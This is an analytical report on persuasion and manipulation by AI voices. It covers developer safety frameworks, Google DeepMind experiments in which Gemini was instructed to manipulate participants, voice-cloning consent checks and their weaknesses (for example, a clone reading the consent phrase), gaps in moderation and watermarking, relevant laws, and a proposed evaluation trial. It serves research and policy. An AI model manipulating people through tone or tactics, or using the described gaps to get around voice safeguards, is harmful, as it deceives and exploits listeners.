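The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The only technical ground he could find for the exclusion was the last criterion, that the harm must be immediate or irreversible. But slow harm could become irreversible if a sufficiently persuasive AI convinced people that they had no reason to stop it.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them. (A trace of it does survive there. One research category, long-range autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out long plans without human direction, including social engineering attacks, which trick people into helping.)

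The covert campaign about basic income achieved little, which suggests that current models are a long way from the system Mowshowitz worries about. But a company that stops measuring persuasion is less likely to notice if this changes.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems come close to posing them.

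An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. The researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack. The point about vagueness is fair, but OpenAI had published such an evaluation eight months earlier, which weakens the point about measurement.

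#### Back on the list, without a test

OpenAI returned to the subject for legal reasons in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law. The code asks providers to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

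In the new document, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of three risks (cyber offence, weapons, and loss of control) but none for the fourth, harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so the category may not include a phone call that frightens one person into handing over their savings.

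The preference for monitoring has some merit, because laboratory trials can badly overstate influence in ordinary life, whereas monitoring tracks what people actually do with a model.

Monitoring is better at finding attempts at persuasion than at measuring their effects. It might reveal that a customer is making thousands of phone calls in a tearful voice, but not how many of the people who paid would have refused a calmer one. Finding that out requires varying the voice, and doing so before release would give the developer time to act on the results.

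### Google's manipulation level

Google's main safety framework still covers manipulation. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it would reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google labels the level exploratory and expects it may change a lot.

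The same version introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons and misalignment, but not manipulation. A model that made phone scams moderately more effective would therefore not reach any manipulation level unless the harm became severe.

Making a model's voice more expressive might also not trigger new tests. Google decides whether to retest an updated model based partly on its modality (text, sound or images), its size, and its scores on general benchmarks. Adding speech to a text model could count as a material change, but giving a speech model a warmer voice probably wouldn't, since this doesn't improve its benchmark scores.

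Much depends on Google's own judgment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the lower levels but criticizes the framework's limited external accountability, because Google doesn't commit to when it will involve outside experts or what information they will receive.

#### Nine studies in text

Google DeepMind has also run the largest published set of experiments on harmful manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

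Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them to one of three conditions:

1. They read a set of cards that favoured one side.
2. They chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate and an order not to deceive.
3. They chatted with Gemini under instructions to pursue the hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics.

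Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it. They could, for example, sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. They didn't learn until the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, so they believed they were spending real money.

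The AI did best in finance, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to invest their bonus. In public policy, it changed beliefs and won more petition signatures but had no significant effect on donations. It did worst in health, where the version without manipulation instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it repetitive, and that the health cards, which looked like reviews from ordinary users, were unusually convincing. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

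#### More manipulation, similar results

The researchers also used an AI model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They had first checked the model's judgments against human ones. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's messages when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

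Despite this big difference, the two versions were often similarly effective at changing people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to measure separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds.

People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. The appeals may not have caused this, because the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, and Gemini may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The appeals were also written, and a message that seems heavy-handed on a screen might work better in a trembling voice, or it might seem even more heavy-handed.

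Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies used only text, and their method of counting tactics would need changes for speech. A model could read accurate facts aloud at a breathless pace and create a sense of urgency that appears nowhere in the transcript, and their grader, which reads only the words, would miss it. The team's definition of manipulation includes getting around a person's ability to reason, which a tone of voice might do.

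In March, Google DeepMind announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that the next stage of its research would go beyond text to examine how "audio, video, and image inputs" contribute to AI manipulation. Read literally, "inputs" means what the model receives, so the plan might cover a model that detects hesitation in a user's voice and exploits it. It is less clear whether the plan covers the model's own voice. The paper itself suggests more broadly that future research look at audio and video interactions.

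### What other developers document

Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that mention harmful manipulation or something close to it. Published safety testing of any kind is uncommon for speech models.

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi et al., 2026) reviews the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 models that can follow spoken instructions, taking the latest model from each family. All but four were open. Only 11 had a documented safety evaluation, though three others discussed safety without specifying the languages tested. Only 8% of the 38 reported any evaluation beyond English.

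Some developers may have run tests that they never published, and these figures count only documented ones. The survey's definition of safety also includes toxicity and bias, so even the 11 documented evaluations may not have involved persuasion. The survey left out systems built for a single task, which presumably excludes some of the most useful tools for a scammer, pure text-to-speech products such as the ElevenLabs software behind the Biden robocall.

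Savoldi and colleagues then built their own test, RedVox, from recordings of volunteers reading harmful or stereotyped requests in five languages. Of the eight models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe responses, at 1.1%, and the open model Voxtral gave the most, at 21.9%. Overall, unsafe responses were about twice as common in the other four languages as in English (10.0% against 5.1%).

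In another 9.9% of cases, GPT-Realtime-2's answer was harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. Simply sorting answers into safe and unsafe would have counted these as good behaviour.

RedVox collects real human voices but grades the results from text. Savoldi and colleagues transcribed the spoken requests and gave the transcripts to GPT-5.5 along with the models' responses. They chose this method because AI graders that work from audio still perform rather poorly.

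### Whether automated graders can hear tone

Listeners can report their own opinions, so a laboratory can measure whether a spoken message changes minds without using a grader. Google DeepMind could therefore keep its before-and-after questions in a voice experiment. But to check thousands of conversations for a threatening or wheedling tone, a laboratory would need either many human listeners or an AI model that can detect that tone in audio.

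Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested the second option in August. They took a sentence a user might say to an assistant, generated it in two emotions, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a reply suited to each. The AI grader heard one version and had to choose the better reply. Because the words were identical, the grader could only tell from the tone which reply was better, and guessing would be right half the time.

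In a harder task, the grader heard a whole conversation in which the user became frustrated after one of the assistant's two possible mistakes. The best reply addressed the mistake that had caused the frustration, so the grader had to notice when the user's tone changed. In both tasks, the instructions told graders to pay attention to the emotion.

| Grader | One sentence | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
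| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Median human | 63.0% | 90.0% |

On single sentences, the best AI model did about as well as a typical person, and neither was very good. People found the task easy when they heard whole conversations, which gave them much more information, but the AI models still performed close to chance.

A model could sometimes distinguish tones of voice and still choose the wrong reply. When Gemini 3 Pro was given both versions of a sentence and had to match each to its reply, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 91.0%. It could tell the tones apart when comparing them, but it didn't reliably use this ability with a single recording. Even on sentences where it passed separate tests of recognizing the emotion and choosing a reply to suit it, it picked the wrong reply 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognize the emotion.

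Miller and colleagues got very similar patterns with recordings of real people, so synthetic speech doesn't explain the failures. The models they tested are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better. The matching result is more encouraging for laboratories because it suggests that an AI grader may be more reliable when it compares two deliveries of the same script than when it judges one alone.

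The audit varied the user's tone but not the assistant's. A grader looking for manipulation would have to notice when the assistant pleads with someone or rushes them, then decide whether the situation justifies it. For example, an emergency dispatcher has good reason to sound urgent, but someone selling insurance usually doesn't.

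## How laboratories and laws restrict AI voices

Laboratories' rules on AI voices mostly cover whose voice a model uses and what the voice says, while lawmakers have focused on whose voice is used and what listeners know about it. Hardly any rules limit how a voice sounds, so most of affective voice control is left to the developer's judgment.

### Whose voice the model uses

OpenAI limited GPT-4o to a short list of preset voices made with voice actors. It trained the model to speak in these voices by using them in its examples of ideal answers. It also built a separate classifier that checks the speech as the model generates it and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset.

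The classifier was needed because, in rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally began to answer in an imitation of the user's voice.

OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests (a recall of 1.0). The tests included other preset voices, clips where the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human speakers. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, which means that about one alarm in 25 and one in 20, respectively, were false.

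Precision depends heavily on how common real deviations are. Suppose half of the test clips were deviations. A precision of 0.96 would then mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal clips. At the same error rate in ordinary use, where deviations are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false, and each one could cut off a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary.

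The classifier is meant to check who is speaking, so a preset voice that sobs or whispers should pass.

GPT-Live uses predefined voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it has safeguards against imitating a real person. OpenAI will remove the older Advanced Voice Mode from ChatGPT's settings on December 11, 2026, but video and screen sharing will still rely on it for now, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

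#### Custom voices for developers

OpenAI lets developers who build on GPT-Live create a voice from a recording or a written description instead of using a preset. The rules for the two methods are quite different.

| | From a recording | From a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Eligible customers, through the sales team | Any API customer |
| Consent | Spoken consent from the voice's owner | No consent recording |
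| Voices per organization | 20 | 100 |
| Main limits | The sample must match the voice that gave consent | Adult voices only, and no imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character |

For a recorded voice, the speaker has to read a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, saying that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI using it. The upload fails if they change the wording. The customer then supplies a sample of up to 60 seconds from the same person.

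The consent sentence stops someone from uploading a clip of a stranger from social media. It may not stop a person who has already cloned the voice elsewhere, because the clone could read the sentence and the two recordings would match. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe any test of whether the consent comes from a live speaker. Having to go through a sales team probably deters more fraudsters than the sentence does.

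The guide also warns that the model copies the sample's tone, cadence and energy along with the voice. A tearful sample might therefore produce a tearful clone, and the guide has no rule against this.

Creating a voice from a description matters more when a persuasive voice imitates nobody. Hyun found that people trust a recommender more when its voice resembles their own, and OpenAI's rules don't stop a company from describing a voice that sounds like its typical customer.

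A voice description can also closely match a real person without naming them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers from reproducing anyone's voice this way without express consent, but a description like "a hoarse woman in her sixties from Boston" fits many people, so it would be hard to tell which of them, if any, the customer had in mind.

#### Dedicated cloning services

Companies that specialize in voice cloning have often required less of their users. Consumer Reports tested six of them in 2025 and found that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify made cloning easy. These four relied mainly on users to declare that they had the right to copy the voice, for example by ticking a box. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, took steps that made misuse harder.

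A declaration helps the company show that the user broke its terms, but it does little to protect the person whose voice the user copies. A spoken consent phrase at least requires that person to say it, or the user to fake it convincingly. Products change quickly, so the 2025 results may no longer describe these six services.

Every consent check also depends on the user going through a company's service. Anyone who runs a publicly released voice-cloning model on their own computer can skip the check, and fraudsters have good reason to.

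### What the voice says

For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation classifier on transcripts of both sides of the conversation. The system blocked output in certain high-severity categories, and also blocked it if the transcript of the user's request contained erotic or violent language.

The second block checked the wording of the request, so it could miss cases where the words were innocent and only the delivery was suggestive. For example, a request to read a shopping list in a very breathy voice contains nothing explicit and would probably have got through.

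During the first limited release of Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all, to avoid copyright problems. The system card lists no similar instruction about crying.

Live speech is harder to moderate than text. A chatbot's developer can hold back a paragraph until a filter has read it, but a person on a call hears the start of a sentence before the model has produced the end. For GPT-Live, OpenAI therefore checks what the user and the model say as the conversation unfolds. When it detects potentially unsafe content, the system can:

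- steer the model towards a safer answer or interrupt it;
- play a spoken safety message;
- show support resources as text;
- end the conversation, in higher-risk cases.

OpenAI may give users who repeatedly abuse the service a degraded version of it, and can act against their accounts. For conversations about self-harm, it offers details of crisis helplines that experts have vetted. Text on a screen wouldn't help someone on an ordinary phone call, but the other measures could work there.

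OpenAI doesn't specify whether these checks analyse the sound or only the words. If they use only transcripts, they could catch a model asking for a bank password but miss the pleading tone of one asking for a donation. Analysing the audio might not solve this yet, because Miller and colleagues' AI graders judged tone poorly across a whole conversation.

It is also unclear how far the checks extend beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI described them in July 2026, two months before it sold GPT-Live to other companies. It didn't mention them when it announced the version for developers, although that version presumably includes the model's safety training.

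### How the voice says it

OpenAI's usage policies, service terms and guides for voice developers set no specific limit on how distressed, intimate or urgent a voice may sound. The closest rules cover what the voice is used for.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also ban scams, impersonation, political campaigning, and using a person's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Using a sobbing voice to demand a ransom breaks several of these rules, whoever the voice sounds like, but using one to ask for donations to a real charity might break none, depending on what counts as manipulation.

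One rule covers the use of affective voice control to detect emotion. Customers may not infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But the rule doesn't cover sales calls, where a company could profit from detecting that the person on the line sounds worried.

The developer documents present strong emotion as a feature. In OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-Live, a sample forest sprite character is supposed to add "a gasp or mock sob" to its replies. A sample for an earlier model, which OpenAI provides with a recording, has the voice start very happy, turn sad midway and finish very angry. OpenAI also says prompts can control its text-to-speech model's emotional range, intonation and impressions, among other things. One sample prompt in the GPT-Live guide tells a horror performer to "soften or stop when asked", but developers can leave that instruction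 out.

#### The Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, about how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) says that spoken answers should be "contextually emotive, as if they are spoken by a human". It also says that the assistant shouldn't pretend to be human or to have feelings.

These two instructions are hard to reconcile in speech, because a model can sound heartbroken without ever saying "I'm sad." The model was probably meant to match the mood of the conversation without claiming an inner life, but the listener may not make that distinction.

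Two other passages from 2025 come closer to limiting how the model speaks. Under the first, the model was not supposed to change how it spoke during a conversation unless someone explicitly asked. Under the second, its prosody was supposed to signal "an appropriate level of engagement". The first would count against a model that slipped into a wheedling tone on its own initiative, but it would not stop a developer from asking for that tone at the start.

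OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update drops most of the style rules. Some of the voice guidance may therefore be gone, since it consisted of style rules. But Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is broadly similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

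#### A technical limit at xAI

xAI's *Prompting Guide* for its speech-to-speech system tells developers that the prompt controls the words, not the sound of the voice. It advises them to remove instructions about speaking rate or switching emotions, or to rewrite them as rules about wording. This is the strictest limit on how a voice sounds, though xAI wasn't trying to prevent manipulation.

A developer who follows this advice can't use the prompt to request a quivering voice. But the guide's stated reason is predictable results, so xAI could drop the limit as soon as the technology improves. The model may also produce an emotional tone to match emotional words.

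#### Why a ban on tones would be difficult

There is a good case for regulating what an AI voice is used for instead of how it sounds. Actors cry in plays, and audiobook narrators need to be able to sound frightened. The same sob can be cruel in a phone call, but a ban on sobbing would mostly block harmless uses.

A company's ban on manipulation is hard to enforce from transcripts when the manipulation is in the tone of voice. A narrower rule might be easier to apply. For instance, a laboratory could forbid a voice agent to simulate its own distress while asking for money. That would rule out the charity adverts with trembling voices that Efthymiou and Hildebrand tested, which some people would consider a loss.

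### Whether listeners know

Disclosure changes what people believe about a voice without changing the voice itself. It can be a hidden watermark or a notice that the listener hears.

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported GPT-Live audio from both ChatGPT and the API. An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound that software can detect but people aren't meant to notice. OpenAI offers a public tool that checks audio files for SynthID, and it sells developers access to the same check through its API. Under OpenAI's terms, customers who design a voice from a description may not deliberately remove such markers.

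On a phone line, a watermark has three weaknesses:

- The person on the call can't hear it. They would need to record the call and upload the file afterwards, by which time the money may be gone.
- Phone networks compress speech and often discard the highest and lowest frequencies, which could damage the pattern. OpenAI's announcement doesn't address this.
- A missing watermark proves nothing, because the voice may come from another company's model or from one that adds no mark.

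A phone company could in principle scan live calls and warn its customers, which would address the first weakness but raise privacy questions. Watermarks are probably more useful to investigators. If Deborah Del Mastro had recorded her kidnapping call and the software had found a mark, the police would have known that the crying was synthetic and perhaps which company's tool had produced it.

A spoken notice works on any line and reaches the listener immediately. OpenAI's terms require customers to disclose clearly that speech in a described voice is AI-generated. Since 2025, California has required some automated callers to tell people when a recorded message uses an AI voice. But a notice depends on the caller's honesty, and a scammer faking a kidnapping won't disclose that the hostage's voice is AI-generated.

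If honest callers disclosed that a voice was AI, the notice would probably reduce trust, as the "AI" label did in Fan and Liu's experiment, without removing the effect of tone. In Van Zant and Berger's first experiment, a notice that reviews were paid didn't noticeably weaken a persuasive delivery. This evidence is only suggestive, because the notice concerned payment and the speakers were human, but it gives a reason to doubt that "this is an AI" at the start of a call would cancel the effect of an expressive voice for the rest of it.

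### What the law covers

Ordinary fraud law already applies to anyone who lies to get money, whatever voice they use. The newer rules matter mainly for calls that are annoying, misleading or manipulative but not clearly fraud.

#### Robocalls in the United States

On February 8, 2024, soon after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. This 1991 law forbids calls to cellphones that use an artificial or recorded voice without the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and courts can triple the amount if the caller broke the law knowingly.

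The ruling covers wholly invented voices as well as imitations of real people. It limits whom a company can call but not how the voice may sound, so once someone has consented, the voice can be as plaintive as the caller likes. The law also doesn't cover calls that customers make to the company or conversations they start in a voice app.

The legal force of the FCC's 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act is less certain than it was that year. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge could now decide independently whether an AI that holds a live conversation counts as an "artificial voice", although the plain meaning of the words seems to favour the FCC.

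The advocacy group Club for Growth petitioned the FCC on August 31, 2026 to allow political robocalls to cellphones without prior consent. The request included calls with AI-generated voices, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which opposed the petition. Schenck (2026) reported in *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition* that one FCC commissioner warned of a "tsunami of robocalls".

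The FCC sought public comments and could have ruled before November's midterm elections, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026). But when the comment period closed on October 19, a spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The consent rule therefore seems to have survived the election.

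The consent requirement probably does more to limit AI persuasion by phone than any of the rules about voices, because a campaign can't have an AI ring a million strangers without their consent. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning goes further than the law, since it applies even to voters who have agreed to a call, but it binds only OpenAI's customers.

#### Impersonation and likeness

Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited impersonating businesses and government agencies. The rule concerns false claims about who is calling, so it can apply even when the voice doesn't imitate a particular person. The AI callers in Heiding and colleagues' MasterCard scam used voices like this, but a real caller who used that script would be posing as a company. In 2024 the agency also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of private individuals, which would cover a caller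 pretending to be someone's daughter.

Unlike the impersonation rule, which mainly protects listeners, voice-likeness laws protect the person whose voice is copied. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over an advert in which another singer deliberately imitated her. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly protects a person's voice against simulation and can also reach companies whose tools exist mainly to make unauthorized copies. Congress has considered a national equivalent, the NO FAKES Act. None of these would help against a persuasive voice that imitates no real person.

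#### The EU AI Act

The European Union comes closest to regulating how an AI speaks. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

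The ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not require imitation, and a tone of voice could count as such a technique. The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, much as OpenAI's usage policies do.

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic audio in a way that software can detect. It also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. The Act set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, two days after OpenAI introduced its watermark. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

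| Rule | What it covers | A persuasive voice that imitates nobody |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling | AI-voiced calls to US cellphones without consent | Covered, whatever its tone |
| FTC impersonation rule | Posing as a business or government agency | Covered if it lies about whom it represents |
| Voice-likeness laws | Copying an identifiable person | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation that distorts a decision | Covered if a regulator can show all the conditions |
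| AI Act, Article 50 | Undisclosed AI and unmarked synthetic audio | Covered, except by the deepfake rule |

Article 5 is the only rule in the table that could apply to the tone itself, and it would be hard to enforce. The charity advert with the trembling voice drew more clicks, but an unplanned small donation is hardly significant harm. A stronger case would be a voice agent that uses an alarmed tone to sell useless insurance to frightened pensioners. Even then, the regulator would have to show that the alarmed tone, and not just the false claims in the script, changed their decisions. The most direct evidence would come from a controlled comparison with a calm voice, but companies have little reason to run one unless someone makes them.

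## Whether persuasion evaluations should test delivery

No law or safety framework clearly requires a laboratory to measure how much tone of voice adds to an AI's influence. A laboratory could run a trial before releasing a speech model, but it would take time and money, and the effect might turn out to be very small. Most of the researchers with relevant findings haven't taken a position on testing voices, so several of the arguments below are extrapolations from their work.

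### The case for testing

Companies already put speech models on ordinary phone lines, while nearly all persuasion trials use typed conversations. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that results carry over from one to the other. When people judged the same AI answers in text and in audio, their preferences changed in different ways for different prompts, and the length of an answer mattered less in audio. Long answers are a big part of how AI wins typed arguments. (The study measured which answers people preferred, though, not whether anyone changed their mind.)

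The best argument against testing delivery is that models may already be most persuasive in text. An AI says fewer words on a call than in a chat window, so a laboratory that tests only text might overestimate how persuasive its model is in speech, which is safer than underestimating it. That seems right for persuasion by argument, but it's less convincing for a caller who wants a security code, because that request takes one sentence.

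Delivery can also change attitudes when the words stay the same. Van Zant and Berger's amateur speakers produced an average effect of 0.21 SD by trying to sound persuasive. *Persuasion Index* (2026), which presents a method of scoring the persuasive techniques in a text, acknowledges that content doesn't fully determine how persuasive a message is, and leaves speech as an open question. The size of the effect for AI voices is uncertain, because Van Zant and Berger's speakers were human and listeners trust a voice less when they believe it's synthetic. A trial would reduce that uncertainty.

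Compliance under stress is a stronger reason to test delivery. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls even while voicing suspicion. A survey of beliefs would make such people look safe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a test of opinions can't replace a test of actions.

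Researchers can't ethically make volunteers believe that a relative is in danger, so a laboratory test would leave out the panic that makes real scam calls work. They can still measure whether people give away something they have a reason to keep. Gausen describes experiments in which 16,000 people played deception games with AI systems. The players had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI, but the AI systems were still better than humans at extracting their secrets.

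Finally, a transcript can't show tone. Nobody disputes this, but a laboratory might reply that it could have an AI model listen for a threatening or pleading voice, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people. Gausen lists five ways to evaluate an AI's influence, roughly in order of cost and complexity:

1. checking whether the model refuses to influence people;
2. automated conversations with simulated users;
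3. red teaming;
4. monitoring real use;
5. randomized trials with people.

Gausen calls the last of these the gold standard, because the effect of an argument depends on who hears it and in what context, and automated tests measure only the model's side. This applies to voices at least as much as to text, since AI graders still judge tone poorly. Even a perfect tone detector would show only how often a model pleads, and Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their success.

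### The case against

#### Information does most of the work

In the contest between AI and expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

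*Listen for a change?* reports a test of something closer to a warm manner. Trained canvassers discussed unauthorized immigration with 1,485 people in the US in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened carefully and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects were still present in a survey five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them process the conversation more, but it did not add to the story's effect.

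Text trials can't show that delivery is unimportant, because they give every persuader the same silent delivery. The 89%, for example, describes differences between typed conversations. The canvassing experiment is harder to dismiss as evidence that content matters most, although the researchers varied how people listened, not how they told the story. If content does account for most persuasion, laboratories should arguably spend their money on testing it, but Hackenburg and colleagues themselves put spoken conversation first among their suggestions for future research.

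#### The effects of voice are small

The most relevant large experiment compared video with text. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) used 72 clips, mostly political adverts and popular videos about Covid-19. For each clip they were assigned, the 7,609 American participants either watched it, read a detailed transcript, or got no information. Compared with text, video made people more confident that the events in the clip had really happened, by 0.26 SD in one study and 0.28 in the other. It increased agreement with the message by only 0.08 and 0.11 SD.

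David Rand, one of the researchers, concludes in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that "watching video is not much more persuasive than reading text". A synthetic voice has no pictures, so its advantage over text could be even smaller.

The same results also support testing delivery. The transcripts moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 SD compared with no information, so video roughly doubled a small effect. Wittenberg and colleagues estimate that up to half of video's persuasive effect came from something other than information. Ben Tappin, another of the researchers, told MIT News that a small advantage could scale up quickly if video reaches many more people. The clips were also recorded, so they couldn't react to viewers as a speech model can to callers.

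Vocal effects also depend on the situation and can reverse. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, an emotional voice raised trust from 3.06 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, but exaggerating the emotion lowered it to 3.47. A test with only one expressive voice might therefore use the wrong amount of emotion and underestimate the risk, though a critic could equally conclude that there is no general ability to measure.

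Velez and colleagues object more broadly that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This objection matters less for phone calls, where the caller chooses the subject.

#### Fraud needs a stolen identity and low costs

Heiding and colleagues argue that the main risk of today's AI scam calls comes from cheap automation, and Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker. If scammers mostly need a familiar voice and cheap calls, laboratories would do better to improve their consent checks than to study emotional delivery.

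That argument is persuasive for calls from a fake relative, but not every scam imitates a familiar voice. Small gains in compliance also matter more when profit margins are narrow. If calls that cost $10 an hour brought in $12, a rise in compliance from 16.5% to 20%, with payments rising in proportion, would more than double the profit. Future systems might also persuade in new ways, and a laboratory would notice this sooner if it had earlier measurements to compare with.

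#### Trials are slow

The four studies that compared AI with expert persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026. ChatGPT's voice moved from GPT-Live-1 to GPT-Live-1.1 in about three months, so a research programme as long as those studies would produce results about a model that had already been replaced. A single trial with recordings should be much quicker, since it needs no debaters and no live matching of partners. But the pace of releases is still a reason not to test every update.

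These arguments make a fairly weak case for testing whether an expressive voice changes political opinions, and a better one for testing whether it gets people to do things. The evidence that persuasion depends on information rather than delivery comes largely from studies of opinions, while the most worrying uses of an emotional voice involve asking people to do something.

### One script, several versions

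The proposed design below combines methods from the existing studies. In its first stage, each participant receives the same scripts in one of four forms: text, flat AI speech, expressive AI speech, or a recording by a human actor.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Flat speech and text | The effect of having a voice at all |
| Expressive and flat speech | The effect of affective voice control |
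| Human recording and expressive speech | How close the AI comes to a skilled human |

Researchers can answer the main question from the second row. They could make both AI voices from a recording of the same actor, with the actor's consent, so that all three spoken versions sound like one person and differences in vocal identity don't affect the result.

*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) provides a precedent for the flat version. It describes diary entries meant to change listeners' moods. To keep the voice constant while the words changed, the researchers asked a text-to-speech model for a flat, emotionally detached delivery at about 150 words a minute. A persuasion trial would instead keep the words constant and vary the voice.

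A monotone baseline can be boring or sound broken, so if the expressive voice beat it, that might only show that people dislike robotic voices. A better baseline would be the model's ordinary voice with an instruction to stay neutral, and listeners should rate both the neutral and expressive versions for naturalness.

For the expressive version, evaluators could test several strengths of emotion in a small pilot and keep the most persuasive, as someone misusing the model would. The trial needs a few dozen scripts, because an effect found with one might not hold for others. Some scripts should contain weak arguments, since a confident voice can make those less persuasive.

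A test of delivery doesn't need a separate group for every accent, age and gender. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on eight experiments. The gender of the AI's voice also made no difference to how people argued in the student debates that Jain and Wang analysed. Using several actors and assigning them at random should be enough.

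#### Measuring what people do

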